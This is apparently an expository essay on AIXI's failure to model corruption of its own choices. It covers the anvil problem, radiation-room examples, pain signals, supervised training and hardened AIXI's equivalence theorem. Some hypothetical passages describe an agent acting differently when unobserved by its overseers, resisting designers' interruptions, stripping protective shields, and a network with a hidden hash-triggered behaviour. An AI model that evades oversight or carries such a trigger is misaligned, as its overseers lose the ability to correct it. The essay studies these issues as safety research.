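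Corruption can be confused with limited computing power because "intended action" can mean two things. If it means the action that ideal AIXI would choose, every approximation error is a corruption, and the two problems can't be distinguished. If it means the action that the agent's actual program would select on undamaged hardware within its time limit, an error caused only by limited computing power is not a corruption. To apply the second meaning, however, the agent has to remember which program it was running at the time and how much time that program had.

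A bounded agent may also find damage easier to foresee than an upgrade. A robot that normally plans ten moves ahead can see the effect of losing half its planning depth by planning only five moves ahead and looking at the result. It can't test a depth of 20 in this way. It could extrapolate from its past gains in performance, but this would not tell it which actions the improved version would choose. Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of reasoning about a much smarter agent Vingean reflection. *Announcing AIXI Labs* (2026), which introduces a safety lab devoted to AIXI, lists as an open question how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

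A theory of corruption may therefore explain how an agent can learn to protect its hardware without explaining how to judge improvements to that hardware. Even the effects of damage are not always predictable, because a flipped bit in a program can turn it into a different program of any kind, not just a weaker version of the original.

### Whether safety research can set computational uncertainty aside

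Many researchers at MIRI worked on computational uncertainty because they expected advanced AI to improve itself by rewriting its own code. Such a system would need to trust a successor whose computations it could not predict. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this harder because it implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proof therefore can't certify a successor that reasons as powerfully as itself, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

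In November 2025 Wyeth argued that this reasoning belonged to an older picture of AI, in which a system starts as a short program that works for well-understood reasons. Modern systems are neural networks with very many parameters, and an AI working as an engineer would probably train a new network rather than rewrite itself line by line. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026) repeats the point, describing self-improvement so far as closer to faster software engineering than to a program rewriting itself.

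Wyeth also doesn't think that people's uncertainty about neural networks calls for a special theory. He compares it to that of a neuroscientist who has a complete recording of someone's brain activity but can't analyse it fast enough to predict the person's next words. She uses a rough summary instead, much as if her instruments had been less precise. Similarly, engineers can run a network on any input they like, but they don't know which inputs it will meet, and they can study that with ordinary experiments. Wyeth thinks a general theory of computational uncertainty would be about as hard to find as answers to the main questions of computational complexity, and he would rather work on other parts of embedded agency that he considers closer to safety.

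The comparison with the neuroscientist works less well when someone has hidden the behaviour on purpose. Suppose a network behaves well except when the hash of its input equals a particular number. The engineers can read every parameter and test any input, but they would have to reverse the hash to find an input that triggers the bad behaviour. Random tests would almost certainly miss it. More precise instruments wouldn't help, because the engineers already have all the data and lack only computing power.

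Wyeth acknowledges two other reasons to study the subject. An AI that is meant to do what its user would want after longer reflection has to estimate the result of thinking that nobody has done. A theory of which computations people can safely delegate might also show which kinds of AI they can safely build. He has some sympathy with both arguments but doubts that either problem is the main obstacle to safe AI. He also considers whether an AI working as an engineer might write a short self-improving program after all, which would bring the old problem back. He replies that if the engineer shares human goals, it will not rush to write such a program unsafely, and if it doesn't share them, people are better off if it cannot pass its own goals on. The first half of that reply assumes that people have already aligned the engineer.

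## The case for robustness, and the objections to it

A robot that ignores threats to its own processor may lose its ability to do anything else. The best-known argument that AIXI would ignore them is Eliezer Yudkowsky's anvil problem. He claimed that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, and so would AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. His reason, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem*, is that neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing its own computations.

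The argument has four steps:

1. People, accidents and natural processes can alter the hardware of any agent that someone builds, and so alter how it chooses.
2. None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a change in how AIXI chooses.
3. Small alterations to its choices therefore don't teach AIXI to avoid large ones.
4. AIXI may therefore destroy itself, for example by dropping an anvil on its processor.

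Everyone accepts that outside events can damage hardware, but they disagree about how much AIXI can learn from such damage, whether its designers can make up for what it can't learn, and how likely it is to destroy itself.

### Ten visits to the hot room

The radiation room poses the same problem with smaller stakes. AIXI expects a reward of 1 from each visit but gets 0.6 on average, so over 100 visits it collects about 60, when it could have had 70 in the safe room.

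The accidents don't make AIXI more cautious. To see why, suppose it considers only two environments. In the reliable one, "clean" always gives a reward of 1 and "break" always gives 0. In the unreliable one, each action has the opposite result 40% of the time. AIXI starts with equal weight on both, so it values its plan to enter and clean at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and it enters.

The radiation strikes the processor before the robot records its action, so ten typical visits leave six entries of "clean" with reward 1 and four of "break" with reward 0. Each of these rewards has probability 1 in the reliable environment and 0.6 in the unreliable one, where the probability of all ten is therefore 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Bayes' rule moves the odds from even to about 165 to 1 in favour of the reliable environment. AIXI now values its plan at 0.998 and is more confident than before that it will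 work, despite four accidents in ten visits.

AIXI treats each "break" as a chess player treats a blunder in an old game, as a bad move to be replaced with a better one next time. It learns nothing more from further accidents as long as it takes the recorded actions at face value, which hardened AIXI does not.

### Hypotheses about damage

AIXI has many hypotheses in which the actions it selects stop working. It can learn that a jammed motor does not turn, or that a flat battery makes every action useless. But it has no hypothesis in which damage changes which action it selects.

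*The Problem with AIXI*, a 2014 mock dialogue by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, treats how much this matters as a central question. Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, argues that AIXI should be able to learn from experience that its actions achieve less when its motor is dead, and that it should therefore protect its body. Rob, who speaks for Yudkowsky and Bensinger, replies that AIXI might expect to go on acting by another route after its body is gone. It might even expect to lift heavier objects by telepathy once its clumsy body is out of the way.

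Rob's reply shows that AIXI has a hypothesis in which total destruction brings new powers, but not that AIXI would believe it. AIXI has a great many absurd hypotheses, and its beliefs depend on how much weight each one has. If a robot has had a broken arm, its experience fits a hypothesis in which broken arms stay broken. The hypothesis about total destruction needs an extra rule that nothing in that experience supports.

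Xia also proposes a scanner that reports the states of AIXI's transistors as observations. Rob answers that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still calculate its future actions as if its memory were intact. The radiation room example supports Rob's answer. AIXI would not change its plan even if the scanner showed that the robot had selected "clean" just before it recorded "break", because its formula predicts rewards from recorded actions, and a recorded "clean" has always earned 1.

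### People who believed in souls

Hutter has long disagreed with the anvil argument. In conversations with Wyeth, he has insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, because people who believed in immaterial souls mostly got along fine. He also expects AIXI to build a model of its body by watching itself through a camera, much as a person watches her hand write.

The comparison with people leaves out a difference between the two kinds of dualism. A sailor who believes in an immortal soul can still notice that he gambles away his wages whenever he drinks, and decide to stay out of the tavern. He can think that wine affects his choices because his belief is only about what his mind is made of. AIXI's dualism is about what can affect its choices, and it rules out the inference the sailor makes. The camera doesn't help either, because it would show the robot breaking things after each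 entry of "break", which agrees with the record.

People can also learn from one another. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob says that he can draw conclusions about himself by watching others suffer brain damage or take drugs, because he thinks of himself as one mind among many. AIXI could watch a hundred other robots malfunction in the hot room and accurately predict that the next one will too, but it would still plan its own visit on the assumption that its choices will take effect.

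However, human dualists have not always drawn safe conclusions. Rob mentions people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but believe that complete destruction of the brain frees it. An agent could likewise fail to generalise from small alterations to large ones, learning that minor damage is bad but still misjudging what an anvil would do.

Hutter's reply is more convincing as a claim about practice. It shows that an agent with a false theory of its own mind can survive for a long time if something else keeps it away from danger.

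### Pain

Pain is part of that protection in people. A designer could similarly give the robot a sensor that lowers its reward when something threatens its hardware. AIXI would learn from its percepts which actions lower its reward, and would avoid them without needing to understand what the signal meant.

People born unable to feel pain know as well as anyone that bodies are fragile, yet they injure themselves badly, for example by walking on a damaged foot until it becomes infected. This weakens the argument from souls, because the people who believed in souls could feel pain. But it also supports the designer's plan, because it suggests that a correct theory of one's own body is not enough to keep it safe, and that a crude signal may provide much of the protection.

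It is difficult to choose how strong to make the signal. Suppose the robot loses a fixed amount of reward each time its sensor detects radiation. AIXI values the hot room at 1, so it will prefer the safe room, worth 0.7, only if the penalty is more than 0.3. A penalty of 0.35 is enough. But suppose there is also a third room with weaker radiation, which switches the robot's action only 10% of the time. That room is really worth 0.9, so the robot should go in.

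| Room | Actual value | AIXI's estimate with no penalty | With a penalty of 0.35 | With a penalty equal to the chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak radiation | 0.9 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Hot room | 0.6 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

The fixed penalty keeps the robot out of both rooms, and the robot loses 0.2 each time it avoids the weaker one. The designer can get both decisions right by setting the penalty equal to the chance of a switch, which in this example is exactly the loss that AIXI fails to foresee. This works only because the designer has already worked out how the radiation affects the robot's choices. The robot only responds to the penalty it is given, and it has no protection from a hazard that the sensor does not detect.

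### Supervised tampering

Perhaps the robot could work out the effects of damage for itself if its designers gave it safe examples. Xia proposes a long training phase in a controlled setting, in which engineers make small, reversible changes to AIXI's hardware. For example, they might hold a magnet to a fuse and let AIXI see that its right arm slows down. Eventually AIXI would have a correct model of its own hardware, and the engineers could release it from the controlled setting.

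If the magnet acts after the record, AIXI can learn the effect and can probably infer that a stronger magnet would be worse. If it acts before the record, the training can have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a cautious robot starts with 10% of its weight on the reliable environment and 90% on the unreliable one. It values the hot room at 0.64 and stays out. Its engineers then bring it in ten times to demonstrate the danger, with the same six successes and four accidents as before. The robot's weight on the reliable environment rises to about 95% and its value for the room to 0.98, and from then on it goes in by choice.

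The engineers can avoid this by adding punishments. Hutter has suggested that a person could watch AIXI and press a button to reward or punish it, and Xia would use the button to lower AIXI's reward a little as it starts to lift the anvil. Rob objects that some dangers come without warning. Punishing AIXI whenever it goes near a cliff is fine if its job is to cure cancer, but not if it has to rescue mountaineers. And if tampering makes AIXI forget that it was tampered with, AIXI learns nothing from the experience.

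Xia replies that AIXI is extremely good at generalising, so after encountering eight deadly things that hurt more as they come closer, it should predict the ninth quite well. Rob accepts that AIXI predicts well but says it would predict the wrong thing. It would learn what its programmers consider deadly, so it would not fear a threat that it expected them to overlook. It might also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button. It might then go to the edge of the cliff when nobody is watching and find that nothing happens.

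The size of the punishments is another problem. AIXI might suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff, and a history of mild punishments would not stop it from jumping to find out. Rob estimates that the punishment it expects would have to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn. That might stop it from jumping, but avoiding so large a punishment might also dominate everything else it did.

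Rob's objections are strongest for dangers that nobody has foreseen. For dangers the engineers know about, training with punishments could work reasonably well, much as parents keep small children away from stairs and stoves before they understand why. Children later learn to judge new dangers to their own minds, such as alcohol, but standard AIXI would still depend on its training for any hazard that changes its choices before they are recorded.

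### Shields and spare processors

A designer can make the corruption less likely instead of teaching AIXI about it. Lead blocks radiation, a fan removes heat, and several processors can do the same calculation so that the system can use the majority result. If these measures work well enough, AIXI's assumption that its choices will take effect becomes nearly true, and its plans become nearly right.

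Voting is very effective when faults are rare. Suppose each of three processors independently switches the action with probability 0.01, and the robot follows the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two processors fail together, which happens about once in 3,400 decisions. In the hot room, where each processor fails with probability 0.4, voting helps much less:

| Processors | Chance that the majority is wrong | Actual value of the hot room |
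|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

With seven processors the hot room is better than the safe room, so AIXI is now right to enter it, although it still expects a reward of 1. The calculation assumes that nothing disturbs the vote-counting circuit and that the processors fail independently, but a failed fan could heat all seven at once.

For most machines, protection of this kind is probably the best answer to stray particles and heat. It is less reliable when the agent can affect the protection. AIXI assigns no value to a shield as protection for its choices, because it expects them to take effect with or without one. If the shield is heavy and the robot could earn an extra 0.01 per visit without it, AIXI will remove it. The designer can bolt the shield on or punish the robot for touching it, but each measure covers only the ways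 of losing protection that the designer has thought of.

Agents that do value protecting their choices from outside influence have a drawback too, because they may also protect those choices from their designers' interruptions.

### Death as the end of percepts

Failing to foresee a danger does not give an agent a reason to seek it out. AIXI experiments only when it expects to gain more reward by doing so than it loses. Whether it would drop the anvil therefore depends on what it expects to happen afterwards.

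Suppose AIXI's present life is worth 0.7, and it gives a 1% chance to the hypothesis that dropping the anvil leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. If it expects its usual rewards to resume when the hypothesis is false, dropping the anvil is worth about 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.703. With a discount factor of 0.999, missing one step of reward while handling the anvil reduces this to 0.702, which is still more than 0.7, so AIXI drops it. If AIXI expects no reward at all when the hypothesis is false, dropping the anvil is worth only about 0.01, so it leaves the anvil alone.

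*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that AIXI as usually defined already has hypotheses that describe its death. This counts against Rob's claim, in Bensinger's dialogue, that AIXI can't conclude that it will die. Some programs run forever without producing another output, so an environment's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. If they are 0.5 and 0.3, the missing 0.2 is the probability that no percept comes. Without a percept the agent can't act again, which Martin and colleagues call death. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves just as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step.

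Because death is worth 0, an agent that knows its environment and can always earn something by staying alive avoids certain death as long as no reward is negative. If we subtract 1 from every reward, a life worth 0.7 becomes worth −0.3, but death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses death if it can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that this effect could be useful, because an agent with negative rewards might destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it became a threat to people. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

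These theorems remove one premise from some versions of the anvil argument, since AIXI can represent its own death. However, it can't learn about death from experience. If one environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, and another produces the same percepts but never kills it, each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the deadly environment by 0.9. Starting from even odds, the safe environment is favoured by about 8 to 1 after 20 steps and 194 to 1 after 50. Only the agent's death could favour the deadly environment, and a dead agent can't update. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the probability of death tends to zero on the path it actually follows, however dangerous the environment is.

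AIXI will not necessarily come to think it can survive anything. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence about the cliff, and the weight it gives to the deadly environment relative to an otherwise identical safe one never changes. Similarly, if AIXI starts out giving enough weight to the possibility that anvils are deadly, it can keep avoiding them indefinitely.

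It is harder to say whether AIXI would avoid the anvil from the start. Rob argues that it would not, because a program that reproduces all of AIXI's experience so far and then stops is longer than one that continues. In a shorter version of *The Problem with AIXI*, he compares AIXI to someone who has had a series of bizarre accidents with a toaster. However bad they were, that person would not conclude that the universe will end the next time he makes toast. If it took 20 extra bits to specify stopping when the anvil lands, the program that stops would have about a millionth of the prior weight of the one that continues, and a slight prospect of reward would be enough to make AIXI test the anvil.

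Xia replies that an environment can also become worthless without stopping. After seeing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, AIXI should strongly expect the numbers to fall to 2 and then stay at 0. Rob concedes this case but says that real experience is far less regular, and that every past run of zeros has ended. His argument is plausible for an agent that has seen little of the world. For an agent that knows a lot of physics and has watched its engineers unplug cameras and motors, the simplest prediction might be permanent zeros after the anvil. Nobody has calculated how much experience that would take.

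Even a well-founded fear of death would address only part of the problem, because in the radiation room the robot survives and keeps receiving percepts. AIXI can give some weight to its own death from the start, but never to the possibility that it will survive and choose badly.

### Whether the argument matters for current AI

In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (March 2026), Wyeth doubts that objections about embeddedness matter much for the relatively gradual progress AI is making. He thinks AIXI's picture of a black-box predictor combined with the pursuit of reward has turned out fairly accurate. Developers first train large neural networks to predict data, then train them further with rewards. He warns that his career may bias him in favour of the theory.

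Wyeth also points out that training with rewards produces a policy, which doesn't have to contain any explicit planning. This weakens the anvil argument as a prediction about current systems, because the argument depends on AIXI's way of planning. A network that has learned habits from experience does not necessarily value a room by assuming that it will act perfectly inside. But it has no guarantee against corruption, since training teaches it to avoid a fault only if the fault affects its rewards during training.

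He is also not sure that the subject is irrelevant. In the comments on the same article, he considers a system that pursues reward until it becomes far more intelligent than people, then realises that it is part of the physical world and stops caring about reward. He says some of his remaining confusion about such cases seems to involve embedded agency, but he doubts whether that is the right way to understand them and is not convinced there is a problem.

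Another of Wyeth's reservations about MIRI's criticism is that it sets a very high standard. Wyeth thinks a rigorous theory of embedded agency would amount to a theory of how to design superintelligent AI, with only the choice of its goals left unsolved. However, most of that difficulty comes from limited computing power, and asking that an agent learn to avoid rooms in which it chooses badly is a much more modest demand.

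*Anvil Problem* gives a reason to meet that demand regardless of the current state of AI. A safe AI would have to avoid unwanted changes to its goals, and the Alignment Forum suggests that it may need a model of itself to do so. The radiation room changes the agent's actions only temporarily, but an agent that can't foresee even that is ill-equipped to foresee a lasting change in its goals.

### What the argument establishes

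The anvil argument does not show that AIXI would destroy itself, because the outcome depends on AIXI's starting weights, its experience and how well its engineers have trained it. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI's failures as an embedded agent as commonly asserted, and they set out to prove some of them for a variant that also predicts its own actions. They found that this variant can fail to learn a very simple environment, but only after an unfortunate sequence of actions that it might never choose.

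Another defence of AIXI is that any learning agent may have no way of recognising a fatal trap it has never met. For example, if pressing a red button is fatal in one world and failing to press it is fatal in another, no agent can be safe in both without some prior information. If AIXI's only fault were that it might not know about anvils in advance, children and every other learning agent would share it.

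The radiation room is the stronger case against AIXI because that defence doesn't apply to it. Nothing in the room is fatal, so the robot can visit a thousand times. It observes every reward correctly, and the evidence that it would do better elsewhere keeps growing. Yet a robot with the fixed rule "always take the safe room" does better than AIXI for as long as the experiment lasts.

This doesn't contradict AIXI's optimality on average over all computable environments, because that result compares agents whose selected actions always take effect. Pain signals, training and shields can reduce the loss, but only if the designer already knows about the hazard. An agent can find such hazards from its own experience only if it can treat a bad past action as evidence about how its surroundings affect its choices.

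## Recomputing past choices: hardened AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter argued about whether AIXI could discover that its own hardware is physical, until they found that they had been assuming different things about what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen. In the usual version, AIXI accepts such actions as given and doesn't treat them as evidence about its environment. Wyeth compares it to someone who takes over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game, and who doesn't infer anything about the game's rules from the friend's bad moves.

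The other version works out what it would have chosen at each past step and ignores the record of what it did. Wyeth, who credits the idea to himself and Hutter, calls it hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. The agent is like someone who has been playing a video game from the start while a friend in another room sometimes hacks in and changes the button presses. The player may never see the altered presses, but can learn how the game responds to each button and plan accordingly.

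### The construction

The starting point is a deterministic version of AIXI, one that always breaks ties between equally good actions in the same way. Call this policy π. Given the percepts e₁, e₂, … that the agent has received, π fixes what its choices should have been:

a\*₁ = π(empty history)

a\*₂ = π(a\*₁e₁)

a\*₃ = π(a\*₁e₁a\*₂e₂)

and so on. Hardened AIXI, written π_hard, repeats this calculation at every step. At step t it chooses π(a\*₁e₁…a\*ₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁), whatever actions the record contains.

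Suppose the robot selects "clean" in the hot room, but radiation switches the action to "break". The robot records "break" and receives a reward of 0. Back in the corridor, ordinary AIXI reads the event as "break, 0", while hardened AIXI recomputes its choice, gets "clean", and reads the event as "clean, 0".

A log of selected actions would also reveal this fault, but not a fault in the planning itself. The recomputation can reveal both, because it happens later, away from the radiation, and still gives "clean".

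The construction also removes an ambiguity in the definition of AIXI, which doesn't specify off-policy behaviour. A recomputed history always contains AIXI's own choices, and the mixture ξ gives every finite sequence of percepts positive probability. The original definition therefore determines everything hardened AIXI does, except how it breaks ties.

### An earlier "reality check"

Other researchers had already studied agents that compare their recorded actions with their own choices. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) considers environments that can simulate the agent and base its rewards on what it would do in situations that haven't arisen. In one of them, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it does what it would have done if all its past rewards had been zero, and −1 otherwise.

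To help agents cope with such environments, Alexander and colleagues define an agent's "reality check", a modified version that first verifies that it would have taken every action in the history. If so, it behaves as usual. If not, it keeps repeating the action it would take at the start. The simulated agent will usually be in a history it could not have produced, so the environment's rule becomes to reward that one repeated action, which the real agent can easily learn. In their experiments, the change seemed to improve the scores of some standard learning agents.

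Without corruption, the real agent provably never freezes, because its history contains only its own actions. This guarantee fails when corruption switches an action. In the hot room, the first switched action would freeze the robot permanently, whereas hardened AIXI replaces the switched action with the recomputed one and continues acting.

Alexander and colleagues also explain why the usual theory could overlook the difference between AIXI and hardened AIXI. The two agents are "traditionally equivalent", meaning that they agree on every history that AIXI can produce. Any measure of intelligence based on rewards in ordinary environments must give such agents the same score. They can be told apart only in environments that simulate the agents or corrupt their actions.

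### The absorbing environment

Hardened AIXI treats corruption as part of the world. To describe the world it then faces, we need an environment that takes the intended actions as input, applies the corruption function f internally, and returns percepts. For a single step, this is the environment ν_f from the discussion of noise. Over several steps the executed actions stay hidden inside it, so its definition has to add up all the sequences of executed actions that could have occurred:

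ν_f(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = sum over a′₁…a′ₜ of ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a′₁…a′ₜ) × f(a′₁ | h′₁, a₁) × … × f(a′ₜ | h′ₜ, aₜ)

Here h′ᵢ is the history of executed actions and percepts before step i. Each term is the probability that f turns the intended actions into a particular sequence of executed actions, multiplied by the probability that ν produces the given percepts in response to that sequence.

For example, suppose the robot intends "clean" on two visits to the hot room and receives rewards of 1 and then 0. Four sequences of executed actions are possible, but only "clean, break" produces those rewards. That sequence has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so ν_f gives the two rewards the same probability.

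### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth's theorem compares two situations. In one, hardened AIXI acts in the original environment ν while f corrupts its actions. In the other, ordinary AIXI acts in ν_f and nothing corrupts it. For every sequence of percepts e₁…eₜ,

P(e₁…eₜ when f∘π_hard acts in ν) = P(e₁…eₜ when π acts in ν_f)

The proof mostly consists of writing out definitions:

1. When the corrupted agent acts in ν, the probability of a full history of executed actions and percepts is ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a′₁…a′ₜ) multiplied by (f∘π_hard)(a′ᵢ | h′ᵢ) for each step i. The first factor covers the percepts and the others cover the actions.
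2. By the definition of a corrupted policy, each of those action factors equals the sum over a of f(a′ᵢ | h′ᵢ, a) × π_hard(a | h′ᵢ).
3. Hardened AIXI ignores the executed actions in h′ᵢ. It chooses a\*ᵢ, which depends only on the percepts, with probability 1. Every other term in the sum is zero, leaving f(a′ᵢ | h′ᵢ, a\*ᵢ).
4. To get the probability of the percepts alone, add up over all sequences of executed actions. The result is the sum over a′₁…a′ₜ of ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a′₁…a′ₜ) × f(a′₁ | h′₁, a\*₁) × … × f(a′ₜ | h′ₜ, a\*ₜ). This is the definition of ν_f(e₁…eₜ ‖ a\*₁…a\*ₜ).
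5. If ordinary AIXI acts in ν_f and receives these percepts, it chooses exactly a\*₁…a\*ₜ. So ν_f(e₁…eₜ ‖ a\*₁…a\*ₜ) is also the probability that AIXI receives these percepts in ν_f, which completes the proof.

Line 3 is the key step, and it fails for ordinary AIXI. Ordinary AIXI reads the executed actions, so after the same percepts it may choose one action if the record contains "break" and another if it contains "clean". The terms of the sum in line 4 would then involve different intended actions, so no single sequence of intended actions could be the input to ν_f.

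Rewards are part of the percepts, so equal percept probabilities give equal expected rewards. The value of f∘π_hard in ν therefore equals the value of π in ν_f.

### Rooms that switch and rooms that swap

After ten visits to the hot room with four accidents, ordinary AIXI favoured the reliable environment, in which "clean" always earns 1, over the unreliable one by 165 to 1. Hardened AIXI rules out the reliable environment after the first accident, because it reads the accident as "clean, 0", which is impossible there. It then puts all its weight on the unreliable environment, values the hot room at 0.6 and takes the safe room, worth 0.7.

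With more hypotheses, the robot takes longer to learn this. Suppose the main rival hypothesis is an environment in which "clean" fails only 1% of the time, and specifying the radiation takes 17 extra bits. The environment with radiation then starts out about 131,000 times less likely than its rival. An accident multiplies its odds by 0.4/0.01 = 40, and a success multiplies them by 0.6/0.99, or about 0.61. Ten typical visits, with four accidents and six successes, therefore multiply them by about 127,000. The two hypotheses are then almost equally likely, and one more accident will keep the robot out.

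Now replace the hot room with one that always swaps the two actions.

| Intended action | Executed action | Reward | Ordinary AIXI reads | Hardened AIXI reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Break | 0 | "break, 0" | "clean, 0" |
| Break | Clean | 1 | "clean, 1" | "break, 1" |

An ordinary AIXI that expects "clean" to earn 1 will see only the first row. It intends "clean", finds "break, 0" in its history, and has no reason to doubt that "clean" would have worked. It can go on earning nothing for as long as it keeps visiting. Hardened AIXI learns that intending "clean" earns 0. If it then tries "break", it earns 1, and it can earn 1 on every later visit by intending the opposite of what it wants to happen. (Wyeth uses the same case to contrast it with self-reflective AIXI, which selects the action it wants to see executed.)

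The robot has to try "break" at least once, though, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose that after the first failure it considers two explanations: the room swaps actions, or no action there earns a reward. If it gives the swap a probability of w, and each visit takes one step, then trying "break" is worth w × 1 + (1 − w) × γ × 0.7, where γ is the discount factor, because a failed test delays the safe room by only one step. This exceeds the safe room's 0.7 if w is more than about 0.19 when γ is 0.9, or about 0.02 when γ is 0.99. The robot will therefore probably discover the swap if it is patient, but may otherwise settle for the safe room.

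### An agent that can see what it does

The record of executed actions is accurate, so ignoring it seems wasteful. Wyeth recovers the information by putting it into the percepts. If the robot has a camera or stands in front of a mirror, and no two of its actions look alike, then its percepts determine which actions it executed.

In that case only one sequence of executed actions is consistent with any given percepts, so the sum in line 4 has only one nonzero term. The theorem therefore holds for complete histories as well as for percepts alone. The probability that corrupted hardened AIXI executes certain actions and receives certain percepts equals the probability that ordinary AIXI receives those percepts in ν_f, an environment that visibly alters its actions.

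The camera can help the robot learn why it fails to clean. A robot that sees only its rewards can't distinguish radiation that switches its action 40% of the time from a cleaning method that fails 40% of the time, because both make the hot room worth 0.6. The difference matters if a shield could cut the chance of a switch to 0.1, which would raise the room's value to 0.9 in the first case but leave it at 0.6 in the second. A single image of the robot breaking something after it intended to clean rules out the second case, if executing "clean" always looks like cleaning.

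Wyeth suspects that human memory works more like hardened AIXI than ordinary AIXI. People remember what they saw their hands do and heard themselves say, and may later reconstruct the decision behind it. He concedes that this argument is far from rigorous.

Wyeth argues that wherever the hardware works, the evidence will favour the view that a robot's choices affect its actions. A robot that watches itself might instead conclude that its choices do nothing, because the physics of the processor produces the executed action. When nothing interferes, though, the recomputed choice predicts the observed action perfectly, while a hypothesis that has to predict the processor's output from physics will sometimes be wrong. If that hypothesis gives the observed action a probability of 0.8 each time, then after 20 actions the evidence favours the recomputed choice by about 87 to 1.

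This argument is weaker for a robot that always does the same thing, because "the robot always cleans" predicts its behaviour just as well as its choices do. But mistakenly believing the spectator hypothesis would do little harm, because if choices have no effect, every action has the same value. Even if the robot gave that hypothesis 90% of the weight, its choice between "clean" and "break" would depend on the hypotheses with the remaining 10%.

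### Conditions on the corruption and the calculation

The equation in the theorem holds for any f, computable or not. Computability matters for learning, because AIXI can learn ν_f only if ν_f is among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter's conditions for membership are that a program can approximate the environment's probabilities from below and that the probabilities of the next percept sum to at most 1. If ν is among the hypotheses and f is computable, ν_f meets both conditions. It meets the first because its values are finite sums of products that a program can approximate from below, and the second because f only redistributes probability among the executed actions.

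Ordinary radiation should satisfy this condition, since f only has to give the probabilities of faults, not the path of each particle. The condition may fail if faults depend on the details of AIXI's reasoning, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, as Wyeth and Hutter point out. For example, if a supervisor blocks an action after simulating a copy of AIXI, or a processor overheats only when AIXI's plans have a certain form, f may be as hard to compute as AIXI itself. In that case ν_f is not among the hypotheses, and hardened AIXI can at best find a computable rule that predicts the faults fairly well.

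Wyeth's f can depend on earlier executed actions but not on earlier intended ones. This is a restriction when damage is lasting and hidden, because estimating whether a processor has a permanent fault requires knowing how often its past actions differed from the intended ones. If f may also depend on earlier intended actions, each line of the proof still holds with a\*₁…a\*ᵢ in place of a\*ᵢ.

The agent also needs an intact record of its percepts, since otherwise it will recompute its choices for a past that never happened.

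Radiation can also reach the hardware that runs the recomputation. A passing fault there does limited damage. The robot may execute the wrong action today, but f already covers wrong actions, provided that their probabilities depend only on the intended action and the history. Tomorrow the robot starts again from the percepts, so the error doesn't carry over. A lasting fault in the program is more serious because the robot may repeat the same mistake whenever it reconstructs its past. It would then compare its experience with the choices of a different policy, and the theorem would no longer apply to it.

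Exact calculation is the hardest condition to meet, because no program can compute AIXI's actions exactly. The best available result is a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on an action within ε of the best, with no indication of when it has settled. Wyeth uses this as his model of a real-world AIXI in *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* (2024). This kind of approximation still works when the agent recomputes its past actions, because the first action settles, then the second, which depends on it, and so on. Wyeth estimates that recomputation multiplies the running time at step t by about t, so step 1,000 takes roughly a thousand times as long.

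Before the program settles, the robot may recompute an old choice differently and mistake the difference for corruption, like the robot that got a faster processor on Tuesday. The mistake may also change every later choice it recomputes, because each depends on the earlier ones. A designer could reduce the problem by making the robot keep old decisions unless the new estimate is clearly better, but the robot would then have to store those decisions, and so rely on a record again.

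### Why equivalence does not mean high reward

Wyeth interprets the theorem as showing that hardened AIXI deals optimally with computable action corruption. That is fair if "optimally" means as well as AIXI would deal with the same disturbance in an ordinary environment. The agent may still earn little reward. If the hot room turned every action into "break", ν_f would give a reward of 0 there whatever the robot intended, and the theorem would still hold, with 0 on both sides.

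The theorem holds for any deterministic policy, intelligent or not, with a\* recomputed from that policy. For example, it holds for a robot with the fixed rule "enter the hot room and break things". Hardened AIXI does better than this robot only because AIXI has ν_f among its hypotheses and can learn from its mistakes.

However, AIXI is not guaranteed to learn enough. Its starting weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and an unlucky choice of language can make it misbehave drastically, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI learns what happens when it follows its own policy, but may never find out what other actions would have earned. Leike and Hutter (2017) explain in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that it doesn't explore enough to remove the bias in its starting weights.

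For instance, suppose a third room has weak radiation and is actually worth 0.9, but the robot initially assigns probability 0.5 to receiving a reward of 0 forever if it enters. The robot therefore values entering at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45. It takes the safe room, learns nothing about the third, and makes the same choice next time. Hardening can't help, because AIXI would do the same in ν_f.

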